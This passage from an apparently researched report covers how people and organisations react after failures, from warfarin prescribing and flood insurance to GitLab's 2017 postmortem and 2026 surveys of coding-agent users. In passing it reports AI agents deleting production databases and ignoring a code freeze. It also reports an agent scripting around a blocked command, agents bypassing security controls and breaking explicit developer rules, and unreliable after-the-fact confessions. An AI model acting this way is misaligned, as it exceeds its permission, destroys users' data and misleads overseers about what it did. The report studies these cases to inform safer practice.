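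The doctors switched away from whichever method had just gone wrong. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on the study, call this rule "win-stay-lose-shift". The rule would make sense if consecutive patients were alike, but they have little in common besides their doctor. The switches slightly worsened outcomes for mothers and babies, including the risk of death, which makes this the clearest case of overcorrection among the four studies.

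Only the immediately preceding delivery had an effect, and the effect disappeared when more than 72 hours separated the two deliveries. More experienced doctors switched more often, which conflicts with the laboratory finding that expertise softened people's reactions to blatant mistakes.

The physician and economist Bapu Jena, writing for the health-policy news organisation Tradeoffs, found the analysis convincing but noted that both hospitals were in one state. He also noted that the data do not include the original birth plans, so they cannot prove that the complication caused a switch.

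Emergency doctors tested more patients for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, after diagnosing a case, even though the diagnosis was not a failure. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 104 US veterans' hospitals. Doctors normally tested 9.0% of these patients for a clot, and they tested an extra 1.4 patients in every hundred in the ten days after a diagnosis. They did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, and diagnosing a collapsed lung did not lead them to test more patients for clots.

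Ly found no statistically significant increase in any of the five ten-day periods that followed, and concluded that the effect did not persist. But it may have lasted longer. None of the five estimates was precise enough to rule out an increase of 1.4 points, and testing over the full 60 days was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before the diagnosis. An increase confined to the first ten days would have raised the 60-day average by much less.

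Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because patients can't sue these doctors for malpractice in civil court. A memorable case seems enough to change behaviour even when nobody made a mistake. But Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether the doctors had been testing too little and briefly did better.

### Nine years of flood insurance

Researchers can study the same question over a longer period using flood insurance purchases. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy coverage, and the federal government sets the price without regard to whether a home has flooded. A jump in purchases after a flood therefore reflects a change in the buyers rather than the price.

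Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined national flood insurance records with the location of every flood that led to a presidential disaster declaration. Among communities with similar geography, chance largely determines which ones flood in a given year, so those that did not flood serve as a comparison. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked at 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated when the same community flooded again.

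Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little information about the risk. People also bought about as much insurance after less costly floods as after costlier ones. They seem to have responded to whether a flood had happened rather than how bad it was.

Purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase was the same whether the flooded community was nearby or hundreds of miles away, and whether or not its flood history was similar. Local stations in affected markets broadcast three times as many stories about large floods.

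Many researchers think too few Americans have flood insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties lack it. If these researchers are right, the 9% rise was a partial correction rather than an overreaction, and the mistake was letting the policies lapse. Gallagher is cautious about this because most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and some of the neighbours may have bought cover they didn't need.

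A reaction that fades is therefore not necessarily an overreaction, although Singh (2019), in an earlier conference abstract, *What Passed is Past?*, infers overreaction from how quickly doctors return to normal. Those doctors may have recognised that the last patient's outcome does little to predict the next one's, while homeowners who return to normal may have forgotten that they live on a flood plain.

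### Availability and forgetting

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named availability. All four studies discuss it as a possible explanation. A hospital admission for bleeding is hard to forget, so the next warfarin prescription feels more dangerous, although the drug is the same. Vivid agent failures are also easy to recall, so availability should make them seem more frequent than they are.

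Gallagher's model of how homeowners learn about flood risk fit the data best when it gave older floods less weight, as if homeowners gradually forgot them. A version that counted every past observation equally, using the same Beta calculation as the worked example about deleted databases, could not reproduce both the size of the jump in insurance take-up after a flood and the speed of the decline that followed.

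If a town has flooded in 5 of the last 50 years, a homeowner who relies only on that record and counts all years equally would estimate the risk at 10% a year. A flood the next year would raise the estimate to 6 in 51, or 11.8%, and nine dry years after that would bring it back to 10%.

Another homeowner gives each year 90% of the weight of the year after it, so the whole past weighs about as much as ten recent years. Starting from the same 10%, this homeowner's estimate rises to 19% after the flood. Nine dry years later it is about 7%, lower than before the flood. Because older years fade, the homeowner worries too much at first and too little later. A software team with a short memory could likewise worry too much about its agents after a failure and too little later, even if the agents never changed.

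Insurance take-up can fall back even if nobody forgets the flood, because newcomers may never have known about it. Gallagher found that take-up fell back faster in growing communities, which have more recent arrivals, than in shrinking ones, but a comparison of counties with high and low migration did not show the expected difference. In a software team, the equivalent would be developers who joined after the deletion and wonder why they need permission to access the database.

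One reaction lasted three days and another nine years. How often people decide explains part of this difference, which availability doesn't explain. A household that renews its insurance annually makes only nine renewal decisions in nine years, while an obstetrician may deliver several babies in three days. Most doctors in Ontario infrequently saw a newly discharged patient with atrial fibrillation, so a year of reduced prescribing may represent only a few decisions. Developers make many decisions a day about what an agent may do, which suggests that their individual caution will fade in days or weeks. A written policy that managers review once a year could last much longer.

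### The hot stove effect

Reactions fade as people forget, but some reactions keep people from finding out that they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People avoid whatever went badly the first time, so they correct only the impressions that were too good. Denrell and March offer this as another explanation for why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change, which is commonly attributed to their character or culture.

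This biases a whole group. Suppose a coding agent saves four hours on half of all tasks and wastes two hours on the other half, so it saves one hour per task on average. A hundred developers each try it once, and each estimates the agent's value as the average of their own results.

After one task, 50 developers believe that the agent saves four hours and 50 believe that it wastes two. They are all wrong, but their average belief, one hour saved, is right. The disappointed half then stop using the agent, and the other half try a second task. Of these, 25 save four hours again and keep their estimate, while the other 25 lose two hours and lower theirs to one hour saved.

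The hundred developers now believe, on average, that the agent saves only a quarter of an hour, though the agent has not changed and nobody has miscalculated. The optimists' average fell from 4 hours to 2.5, but the pessimists stayed at minus 2 because they had no new results. If the pessimists had tried the agent once more, half of them would have found it worth using, and the group's average would have returned to one hour.

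Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose the disliked option less often but don't avoid it completely. A team that halves its use of agents after a failure will still correct an overly pessimistic view of them, but more slowly than a team that keeps using them as much as before.

The field studies fit this reasoning fairly well. Obstetricians continued to perform both kinds of delivery, and their reaction soon vanished. Doctors who prescribe less warfarin see fewer patients do well on it, and the reaction among warfarin prescribers lasted at least a year. Homeowners can see whether their town floods even if they have no insurance, so their long reaction must have another cause. None of the studies tested the hot stove effect directly, and the two groups of doctors differed in many other ways.

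Information from elsewhere can break the pattern. Participants in the flood-protection experiment kept seeing the algorithm's forecasts whether or not they used them, and their trust recovered. A team that has banned agents from production can get similar information by running them on a copy of the production system, or by asking a neighbouring team for its records of agent use.

### Being told of a risk and living with it

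Most developers have never lost a database to an agent, but they have read about someone who did and have completed many uneventful sessions of their own. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions based on a description of the risks, such as a medicine leaflet, from decisions based only on personal experience. Their examples of the second kind include deciding whether to back up a hard drive.

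When people choose between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the certain loss at first, although the average loss is the same for both. If they choose repeatedly and see the results, they come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds, a reversal called the description–experience gap.

Sampling error explains some of the gap, because anyone who watches that gamble five times has a 77% chance of never seeing the loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap reflects such unrepresentative samples and not a special way of weighing rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people who learn from experience underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. The dispute matters less to software teams than to psychologists, because unrepresentative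 samples are unavoidable when failures are this rare. An agent that does something destructive once in 2,000 sessions will usually have a clean record over a few hundred, so such a record doesn't prove that the agent is safe, even if it feels like proof.

The findings about described risks transfer less easily because the descriptions in these experiments give exact probabilities, whereas a viral post about a deleted database gives none. In the flood study, people who saw the flood on television reacted a third as much as those who lived through it, which also counts against the idea that hearsay produces the strongest reactions. But the television viewers reacted regardless of whether the news was relevant to them.

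Even when people experience a rare loss themselves, their reaction may not peak straight away. *Reliance on Small Samples, the Wavy Recency Effect, and Similarity-Based Learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) reports that, immediately after a rare loss, people making repeated choices become less inclined to act as if it will recur. Their avoidance then builds over later rounds before it fades.

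The warfarin results show a similar pattern, with a larger drop in prescribing after the first 90 days than during them. But laboratory rounds are a poor guide to months of medical practice. Choudhry and colleagues point out that some doctors may not have heard about the bleed at first, and the confidence intervals overlap enough that the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

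### What to expect of software teams

Teams that stop using agents after a failure will probably overcorrect for the longest. They get no new results of their own, so ending the ban depends on something outside the team, such as a new model, a change of manager or a colleague's good experience, which could take months. Keeping the ban would be reasonable only while the hazard remains and a less burdensome restriction is unavailable.

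A team that loses data but keeps using agents will probably be much more careful at first, then relax within days or weeks as ordinary sessions make the failure harder to recall. This is harmless if the team has removed the hazard, but risky if its only protection was a promise to read every command. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewing policies to keep insurance at the level people choose just after a flood. Similarly, a team can revoke a token or add a deny rule in the first week, while everyone still cares, so that the restriction remains after they relax.

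People who only hear of a failure should react less strongly than the victims, but there are far more of them, and they are more likely to change the wrong thing. A company might ban an agent because of a story about a tool it doesn't use, and leave its own production credentials where they were. Some evidence from medicine suggests the reaction may be short. Ly describes earlier research in which doctors ordered more scans after a patient's injury report against someone in the same practice, but soon stopped ordering the extra scans. In software teams, the reaction should fade with the news coverage unless somebody has turned it into a rule.

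Beginners would probably change their views more in response to such stories than daily users do. That would sometimes be reasonable, because beginners have less experience to weigh against a new story.

Daily users with hundreds of good sessions will probably underreact, both to other people's failures and to hazards in their own systems. They are also the most likely to switch on auto-approve and the least likely to check what an access token allows. Their underreaction can continue until an agent triggers the hazard, and seniority may not prevent it.

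The typical reaction may be hard to detect, whether it is too strong or too weak. Apart from the drop in warfarin prescribing, the field studies found small effects of one or two percentage points for the doctors and a 9% rise in insurance policies. Even with 704 pairs of patients, Choudhry and colleagues could not reliably detect a rise of less than 30% in the odds of prescribing warfarin after a stroke, and they estimated that detecting a 15% rise would take 5,000 patients. Researchers studying a few dozen software teams could easily miss a real change in delegation, or mistake an ordinary fluctuation for one.

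## GitLab, 2017: how a postmortem turns one failure into policy

People's caution after a failure tends to fade, so a team that wants a safeguard to last has to write it down and assign someone to build it. Software companies usually do this through a postmortem, a written record of an incident, its causes and the repairs that should follow. GitLab, a code-hosting company, published an unusually complete one in 2017 after a tired engineer deleted its production database. Agents later became known for this kind of mistake, but GitLab had to decide how far to trust a person who had made it.

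### A deletion on the wrong server

GitLab.com ran on a primary database and a standby copy that could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge of activity left the standby too far behind to catch up. Engineers had to empty it and copy everything across again, but the copying tool hung without a useful message. The tool was waiting for the primary, as it normally does, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this.

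The engineer working on the problem had planned to stop at about 11 pm his time, according to an earlier account by GitLab (2017). He guessed that leftover files were blocking the tool and meant to delete the standby server's database directory, but he ran the command on the primary server. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, with about 4.5 GB of 300 GB left. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, said in Increment's *the benefits of transparency* that the engineer reported his own mistake in the company chat several minutes before monitoring raised an alarm.

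GitLab had five methods of copying or backing up its data, and none worked reliably. The nightly backup had been failing because its backup program was too old for the database, and the mail system rejected the emails reporting each failure. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the team assumed the other methods were enough.

The company recovered using a copy the same engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

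During the recovery, GitLab made its working notes public and streamed the repair on YouTube, where the audience peaked at about 5,000. Sijbrandij doubted that this made the repair faster, but the company added both practices to its instructions for future major outages.

### The repairs and the engineer's access

GitLab called the engineer "team-member-1", but he has since written about the deletion under his own name, Yorick Peterse. Two days after the deletion, he submitted the draft postmortem himself (Peterse, 2017, *Add database post-mortem blog post for Jan 31st*).

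The published postmortem uses the "5 Whys", a method in which investigators ask why something happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. The first chain of questions traces the deletion back to the surge of activity, part of which came from a job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account after a troll had reported it for abuse. The second traces the slow recovery to the fact that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. This was the more useful discovery, because with untested backups almost any deletion could have become a disaster.

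The postmortem ends with a list of 15 follow-up items, most with a public ticket. A GitLab employee tracked these and some related work in *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress*. When it was last edited, 15 of its 19 entries were ticked. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Follow-up | Problem it addressed | Status in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Command prompts that show which server an engineer is using | Peterse mistook one server for another | Ticked |
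| Better instructions for rebuilding a standby | Nobody had documented the tool's silent wait | Ticked |
| Monitoring of backups | Backups failed without anyone noticing | Ticked, but a note says the new backup system had no monitoring yet |
| An owner for data durability | Nobody was responsible for testing backups | Ticked |
| Automated test restores | Nobody knew whether the backups worked | Open, moved to another task |
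| A safer way to remove accounts reported for spam | Deleting an employee's account added to the load | Open |
| Recovery plans for everything except the database | Other systems might have similar gaps | Open |

A ticked item was not always a finished repair. The item for disk snapshots was ticked, for example, although a second task had replaced it and was waiting for a third.

The most important open item was automating the test restores. In the meantime, staff did some of this work by hand, practising on occasional "backup appreciation days" (GitLab, *Backup Appreciation Day 2017-08-03*, 2017). A later GitLab runbook, with figures from June 2020, describes a daily automatic check. The company also added a copy of the database that deliberately lags behind the original. When a user accidentally deleted a label from many tasks, staff used this copy to recover the data in under 90 minutes,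 according to GitLab (2019). The loss was much smaller than the one in 2017, when GitLab had no such copy.

Other weaknesses reappeared in the incident described in GitLab's *Post-mortem for 2018-03-12 incident* (2018). The monitoring system detected a fault quickly, but its alert reached nobody, much like the rejected emails a year earlier. The team was also slow to start the postmortem.

GitLab decided against restricting what its engineers could do. A copy of the working notes saved by zph (2017), in *Database Incident*, includes a to-do item from the night of the deletion about blocking the delete command for the database directory. Whoever added it doubted that the block would be necessary with proper backups. In its postmortem, GitLab argues that such a block would prevent one kind of accident but leave many other ways to lose data. Grigorev's example of an agent that used a script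 to get around a blocked command supports this.

Peterse wrote that he had better not run anything with administrator rights "any more today", The Register reported. This self-imposed limit seems to have been the only one on his access. He had qualified for promotion to senior developer before the outage, and GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced in March that the promotion would go ahead. In August, colleagues gave him a full restored copy of the production database for experiments. He worked on GitLab's databases for at least another year and left the company in December 2021, according to his *What it was like working for GitLab*.

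GitLab's decision to keep Peterse's access seems to fit the evidence. He had a long record of good work, and most of the damage came from faults in the backups that he had not caused. But the wider decision not to restrict engineers carried a risk. In November 2022, an engineer's routine work on a local computer took down the whole site, according to GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022), and the company began considering read-only access to production as the default. That default might have prevented the 2022 outage, but it would have helped less in 2017, because Peterse needed to delete files to repair the standby.

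### What "blameless" means

GitLab's treatment of Peterse follows a practice that John Allspaw described in 2012 on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace. In the essay, available on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, Allspaw argues that punishment makes organisations less safe. Engineers who expect a reprimand leave out details, so managers learn less about how the work is really done. Hidden faults remain until they cause another accident, and the next engineer has even more reason to keep quiet.

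The alternative is to let engineers explain without fear what they did, what they saw and what they assumed. Allspaw assumes that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, and asks why it did. Engineers are still accountable, because they have to give a full account and help design the repairs. At GitLab, only Peterse could explain why he had deleted the directory, and his explanation showed that the tool's lack of output was part of the problem, which firing him would not have fixed.

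Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on keeping large services running, also recommends blameless reviews and adds ways to keep their lessons from being forgotten. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or an outage above a set length. Otherwise, they may study only the vivid failures that upset people. Senior engineers check the draft and the priority of each repair, and the team stores the postmortem where others can find it. Some groups meet to read postmortems that are months or years old. New staff re-enact an old incident in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune to learn about failures from before they joined.

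Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but the chapter includes no figures, and Google's other large investments in reliability could also explain the reduction.

### Hindsight, extra complexity and unfinished repairs

A blameless review can still reach the wrong conclusion. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook considers hindsight the main obstacle to investigating accidents. Once readers know that Peterse deleted the wrong directory, the late hour and the hanging tool look like obvious warnings, though on most evenings they would have led at worst to a slow repair. In a postmortem of an earlier outage, GitLab (2015) italicized comments written with hindsight, which at least lets readers separate them from what the engineers knew at the time.

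Cook also rejects the idea of a single root cause. He argues that serious accidents happen only when several faults combine, and that investigators who pick one often do so because they want something specific to blame. The 5 Whys can encourage picking one cause, because each answer leads to only one further question. GitLab partly avoided this by following two chains of questions.

Cook argues that measures added after an accident usually make a system more complicated, which gives it more ways to fail. The University of Cambridge, which runs its own copy of GitLab's software, had an example in March 2019. According to its *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report*, an engineer testing a disaster recovery procedure did not notice that a code change had made the live system the default target. The test overwrote the live site with the previous night's backup, and users lost a day's work, as the university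 told them in *Data loss incident* (2019).

Teams should still test backups, since GitLab shows what happens without tests. But they should review safety measures like any other change and remove those that no longer help. Google's chapter suggests five questions for reviewing a postmortem, including whether the analysis went deep enough and whether the action plan is appropriate, but none is about when a new rule should end. A team may then keep an approval step for years because nobody remembers the reason for it and nobody wants to be responsible if removing it goes wrong. Amazon guarded against this by limiting its extra reviews to 90 days.

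Teams can also write good action items and never finish them. In Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, a practitioner admits preparing carefully for the first blameless postmortems and then failing to keep up the effort. GitLab's tracker is encouraging, but it covers one company after a very public failure, when customers were watching to see whether it kept its promises. Figures on how many action items ordinary software teams complete seem scarce, so the best evidence on whether organisations learn from serious errors comes from other industries.

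### Do organisations learn from one serious error?

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studies rocket launches, where failures are costly and hard to hide. It covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They also seemed to retain 89% of what they had learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would retain 56% of the lessons from a failure after five years, but only 12% of the lessons from a success after two.

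These percentages are estimates from a type of statistical model that has a serious problem. The model predicts each launch result from the numbers of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017) point out in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that from one failure to the next, the record is always a run of successes ending in a failure, so failure appears to become more likely as successes add up. If the overall failure rate is in fact constant, the model offsets this false increase by wrongly estimating that past failures make new ones less likely.

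To demonstrate this, Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure and no learning. Under the standard model, each past failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the entire risk. Over many simulations, the model produced statistically significant effects nearly half the time instead of the expected 5%. They did not rerun the rocket study, and its extra controls may have reduced the problem. When they used a different method on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely.

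Drug companies seem to learn from serious errors and then forget. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on firms that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. About a third of the 146 firms had a serious drug error, according to Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?*. After an error, firms tested their drugs more and applied for fewer patents, but the effect on safety weakened over time, other priorities returned, and further errors followed.

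In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Polidoro gives several reasons why organizations forget. The press and public lose interest, while new products and cost cuts come to seem more urgent. A period without errors also makes people feel safe, even if the extra precautions prevented the errors.

The fall in patent applications doesn't prove that the firms overcorrected, since more testing may have been worth some lost innovation. But even professionals with formal safety procedures followed a pattern that resembles the rise and fall of flood insurance. A software company could similarly restrict agents after a deletion, go a year without incidents and then conclude that the restrictions were unnecessary.

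### When an agent made the error

A blameless postmortem relies on the account of whoever made the mistake. Peterse could report what he had seen and believed that evening, even if his memory was imperfect. When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the underlying model writes a new answer based on the conversation, which by then usually includes the user's accusation. The model has no separate record of the computation that led to the command, and some of the conversation may be missing if the software has condensed it. The explanation may be correct, but a wrong one could sound just as convincing.

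The confessions by Replit's agent and the agent at PocketOS were unreliable on details that outsiders could check. Such confessions make a failure more vivid but explain little about it. A log of the commands, their results and the credentials used is better evidence. Any reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is also better evidence, because nobody had accused it of anything yet, though that reasoning may be incomplete too.

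Investigators can also rerun the same situation with an agent, which they could never do with Peterse. Wang and colleagues did this in their offline rebuilds. A team can do it on an isolated copy of its system, but it needs enough runs. If an agent causes damage in 20% of runs, five runs in a row will all be clean about a third of the time, while 15 in a row will all be clean only about 4% of the time.

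Cook argues that an identical accident is very unlikely to recur because the hidden faults in a system keep changing. This is less reassuring with agents, since thousands of teams may run the same model with similar tools.

An agent is also much easier to replace than an engineer, since switching models takes only a change of settings. Allspaw criticises the "bad apple" theory, which holds that an organisation can eliminate errors by removing the people who make them. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how the astronomer Maskelyne fired an assistant in 1796 whose observations didn't match his own, and how another astronomer later traced such differences to systematic causes. Switching to a different model after a deletion can be the same mistake.

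But a newer model may be safer, so replacing an agent after a failure is more reasonable than replacing a person. The team can check by rerunning the incident with the new model, and can use the same test to decide when to lift a restriction it introduced because of the old model's behaviour. Removing a dangerous token should still be permanent. An agent, unlike Peterse, won't normally remember the incident in its next session, so the team has to record the lesson in permissions or written instructions.

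Amazon and the press disagreed over whether to blame "user error" or "AI error", and that choice affects what a team repairs. "User error" suggests training, narrower roles or a second approval, while "AI error" suggests a different model, a stricter approval mode or a ban. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of accident reports from US natural gas pipelines between 2002 and 2012, gives some reason to be wary of such labels. After operators attributed failures to human error, they had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The researchers think the focus on human error took attention away from other risks. If "AI error" has the same effect, a team may spend weeks comparing models while its backups remain on the same disk as its data.

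The people around the agent still need protection from blame. Unlike the agent, an engineer who approved the destructive command or left a token in a file could lose their job. If managers treat every such incident as user error, engineers have a reason to hide their part in it, or to hide that they used an agent at all.

The rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a standard guide, covers AI's impact on the field. A useful postmortem of an agent incident would record at least the model version, the instructions, the approval mode, the credentials the agent could access and the results of any reruns. Many teams couldn't provide these details because they don't log what their agents do.

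With logs, teams could also learn from failures that almost happened. Desai recommends studying small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a disaster, according to *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010). NASA did little of this in 2002, when the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch but completed its mission. The next year, the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes. A software team could require a short postmortem whenever a deny rule stops an agent from deleting production data. The team could then trace much of the same sequence that leads to a real deletion and decide what to change before losing customers' data.

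## Surveys of 2026: what agent users do after a failure

GitLab tracked its repairs in public tickets, but most teams don't record how they change their use of agents after a failure, so researchers have to ask users or read their sessions. Three studies did this in 2026. Two found that people who had experienced or knew of agent failures were more relaxed about delegating than others were. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, but it has several other possible explanations.

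### Failures people had and failures they imagined

Mittal and colleagues, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, surveyed 73 people in July and August. Most used agents many times a day, and 45% worked in software engineering. Each participant considered five types of failure from a list of 23. For each type, they read a definition and a story of about 150 words based on Reddit posts, then said whether they had experienced it, could imagine it in their work, or did not expect it to happen there. They also rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

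Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who could imagine it and 64 from people who did not expect it. The table compares the last two groups with the first, after adjustment for differences between participants and between types of failure.

| Rating, compared with people who had experienced the failure | Could imagine it | Did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
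| Seriousness | 0.60 higher | 0.84 higher |
| Ease of noticing | 0.48 lower | 0.34 lower (not statistically significant) |
| Willingness to delegate again | 0.87 lower | 0.98 lower |

Mittal and colleagues compare this pattern to the description–experience gap. However, that gap concerns how people weigh the chance of a loss, while these participants were rating failures, real or imagined, that had already happened.

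The groups also answered different questions. Experienced participants described and rated their most recent failure of that type, while the others rated how serious such a failure would be if it happened to them. One of the 23 types is taking a drastic action without asking, which covers anything from deleting a file to dropping a database table. A developer whose agent once deleted a scratch file would rate that deletion, while a colleague who had never had the problem might picture a lost database. Their ratings could differ widely even if they agreed on how serious each incident would be.

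The ratings fit this explanation. People who could imagine a failure happening to them and people who did not expect it differed by only 0.24 points on seriousness and 0.11 on willingness to delegate. The large gap was between people who rated a real event and those who rated an imagined one. Familiarity with failures could produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

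People were much less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed or disabled a security control to get on with its task than after most other failures. Their average willingness was 2.14, 0.90 below the average for other failures. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated this type of failure had experienced it, and the other 12 imagined it, which pulled the average down. But this explains only about 0.2 points of the gap, because imagined answers made up 71% of the ratings for this type and 48% for the others.

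People may object to an agent acting without permission as much as to the damage it does. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, describes "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did something competently but regrets that it acted without permission. Fifteen participants wanted better previews of the agent's actions, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. Such objections may not keep people away for long, though. Lemkin was furious that Replit's agent had ignored his code freeze, but he was using it again the next day.

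### What people remember without help

Before showing participants any stories, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their memories covered 14 of the 23 types. How often participants recalled a type had no detectable correlation with how many later recognised it from the stories (−0.06). The clearest case is excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned even though 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

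With only 36 memories spread over 23 types, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the 6,623 failures in the researchers' collection of Reddit posts correlated no better with participants' experience (0.03). Reddit users reported agents exposing private information nearly twice as often as they reported flattery, although only 1 of the 14 participants who rated such exposure had experienced it. A team that decides what to restrict by asking around for recent problems will probably hear about the failures people find worth retelling, which are not necessarily the most common.

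### A new instruction or a tighter permission

Participants also described what they had changed, or would change, after each failure. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common remedy was a new instruction to the agent, which made up 36% of longer-term changes. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it leaned towards instructions and manual checks. One person who had experienced a failure threw away all the agent's work on a task and redid the fix by hand, then began to spell out the limits of each task and read every change before saving it to the project. This person rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

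Mittal and colleagues regard the experienced users' remedies as more pragmatic. This is fair for many everyday failures, since no permission setting will stop an agent from flattering people. But when a failure has revealed a dangerous permission, the people who only imagined the failure have the better remedy. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined real sessions and found that the most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit rule set by the developer. This complaint appeared in 38.33% of the episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of trouble fell. The figure doesn't measure how often agents disobey, because developers have no reason to comment when an agent follows a rule. But it suggests that giving an agent an instruction is a poor substitute for removing a credential.

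The two groups may also differ partly because they rated different failures. Even experienced users tended to propose permission changes after an agent had overstepped its authority. Bypassing security controls is one such failure, and most of the people who rated it had only imagined it.

### Knowing of incidents and approving without looking

In August and September, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in a study led from North Carolina State University. They asked whether developers knew of any security or privacy incidents, or concerning practices, involving agents, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one incident or concerning practice, 103 (70%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Of the 46 who reported none, 20 (43%) did.

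The researchers summarise the difference as an odds ratio, the measure used in the warfarin study. The odds of having the habit were 103 to 44 among people who knew of incidents and 20 to 26 among the others, a ratio of about 3 (3.02 by the exact method that Wu and colleagues used). The habit was only about 1.6 times as common in the first group (70% against 43%). Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the behaviour is common.

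After adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited, the odds ratio was 2.76. In a group where 43% have the habit, that would raise the share to 68%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 5.78, or a share of 50% to 82%. The evidence that the association is positive is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

The 70% includes any developer who habitually approved at least one type of action without close review, which is not always a mistake. The most common type was access to the internet and outside services, which can be harmless; 36% often approved it without looking closely. But 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely.

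"Awareness" is also a loose measure, since it could mean losing a database, reading about someone who did, or noticing that an agent had written a password into some code. Concern wasn't significantly linked to safeguards either, in any of 80 comparisons, though most respondents (62%) were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Concern was linked to some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from prompts.

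### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into overlapping categories. Most (66%) wanted agents to be more reliable, 35% wanted to see what an agent was doing and why, 34% wanted to put firm limits on it, and 19% wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. One developer would allow much more if it were hard for an agent to do serious damage unnoticed.

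The low figure for undoing mistakes is surprising, because in the publicised deletions, Lemkin's rollback, Grigorev's hidden snapshot and Railway's recovered data turned potentially permanent losses into delays of hours or days. Among the 90 people who answered both the question about autonomy and the one about what single thing they would improve about agents, 32% mentioned limits in the first answer but only 12% in the second. Developers seem to think about limits mainly when someone proposes giving agents more autonomy.

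Developers tended to want an agent to check in about the kinds of problems that usually made them step in. Of those who intervened when an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when spending exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest. Wu and colleagues found similar links for misunderstood tasks and unrequested changes. But developers who stepped in to stop destructive commands were not significantly more likely than others to want any particular check-in, perhaps because 65% of all developers already wanted one before changes to critical or production code.

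### When a session goes wrong

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyzes logs instead of survey answers. It covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, all from developers who had made their logs public. The researchers used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 90.50% of these, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes, or about one per 1,870 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. However, the model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

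The outcome is clear from the logs in only 1,504 episodes, because developers complain about failures more often than they confirm repairs. In 91.49% of those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The developer took over in the remaining 5.52% (about 83 episodes). Takeovers were most common when the agent had done more than the developer asked (13.33%), probably because undoing the changes is easier than explaining what to put back.

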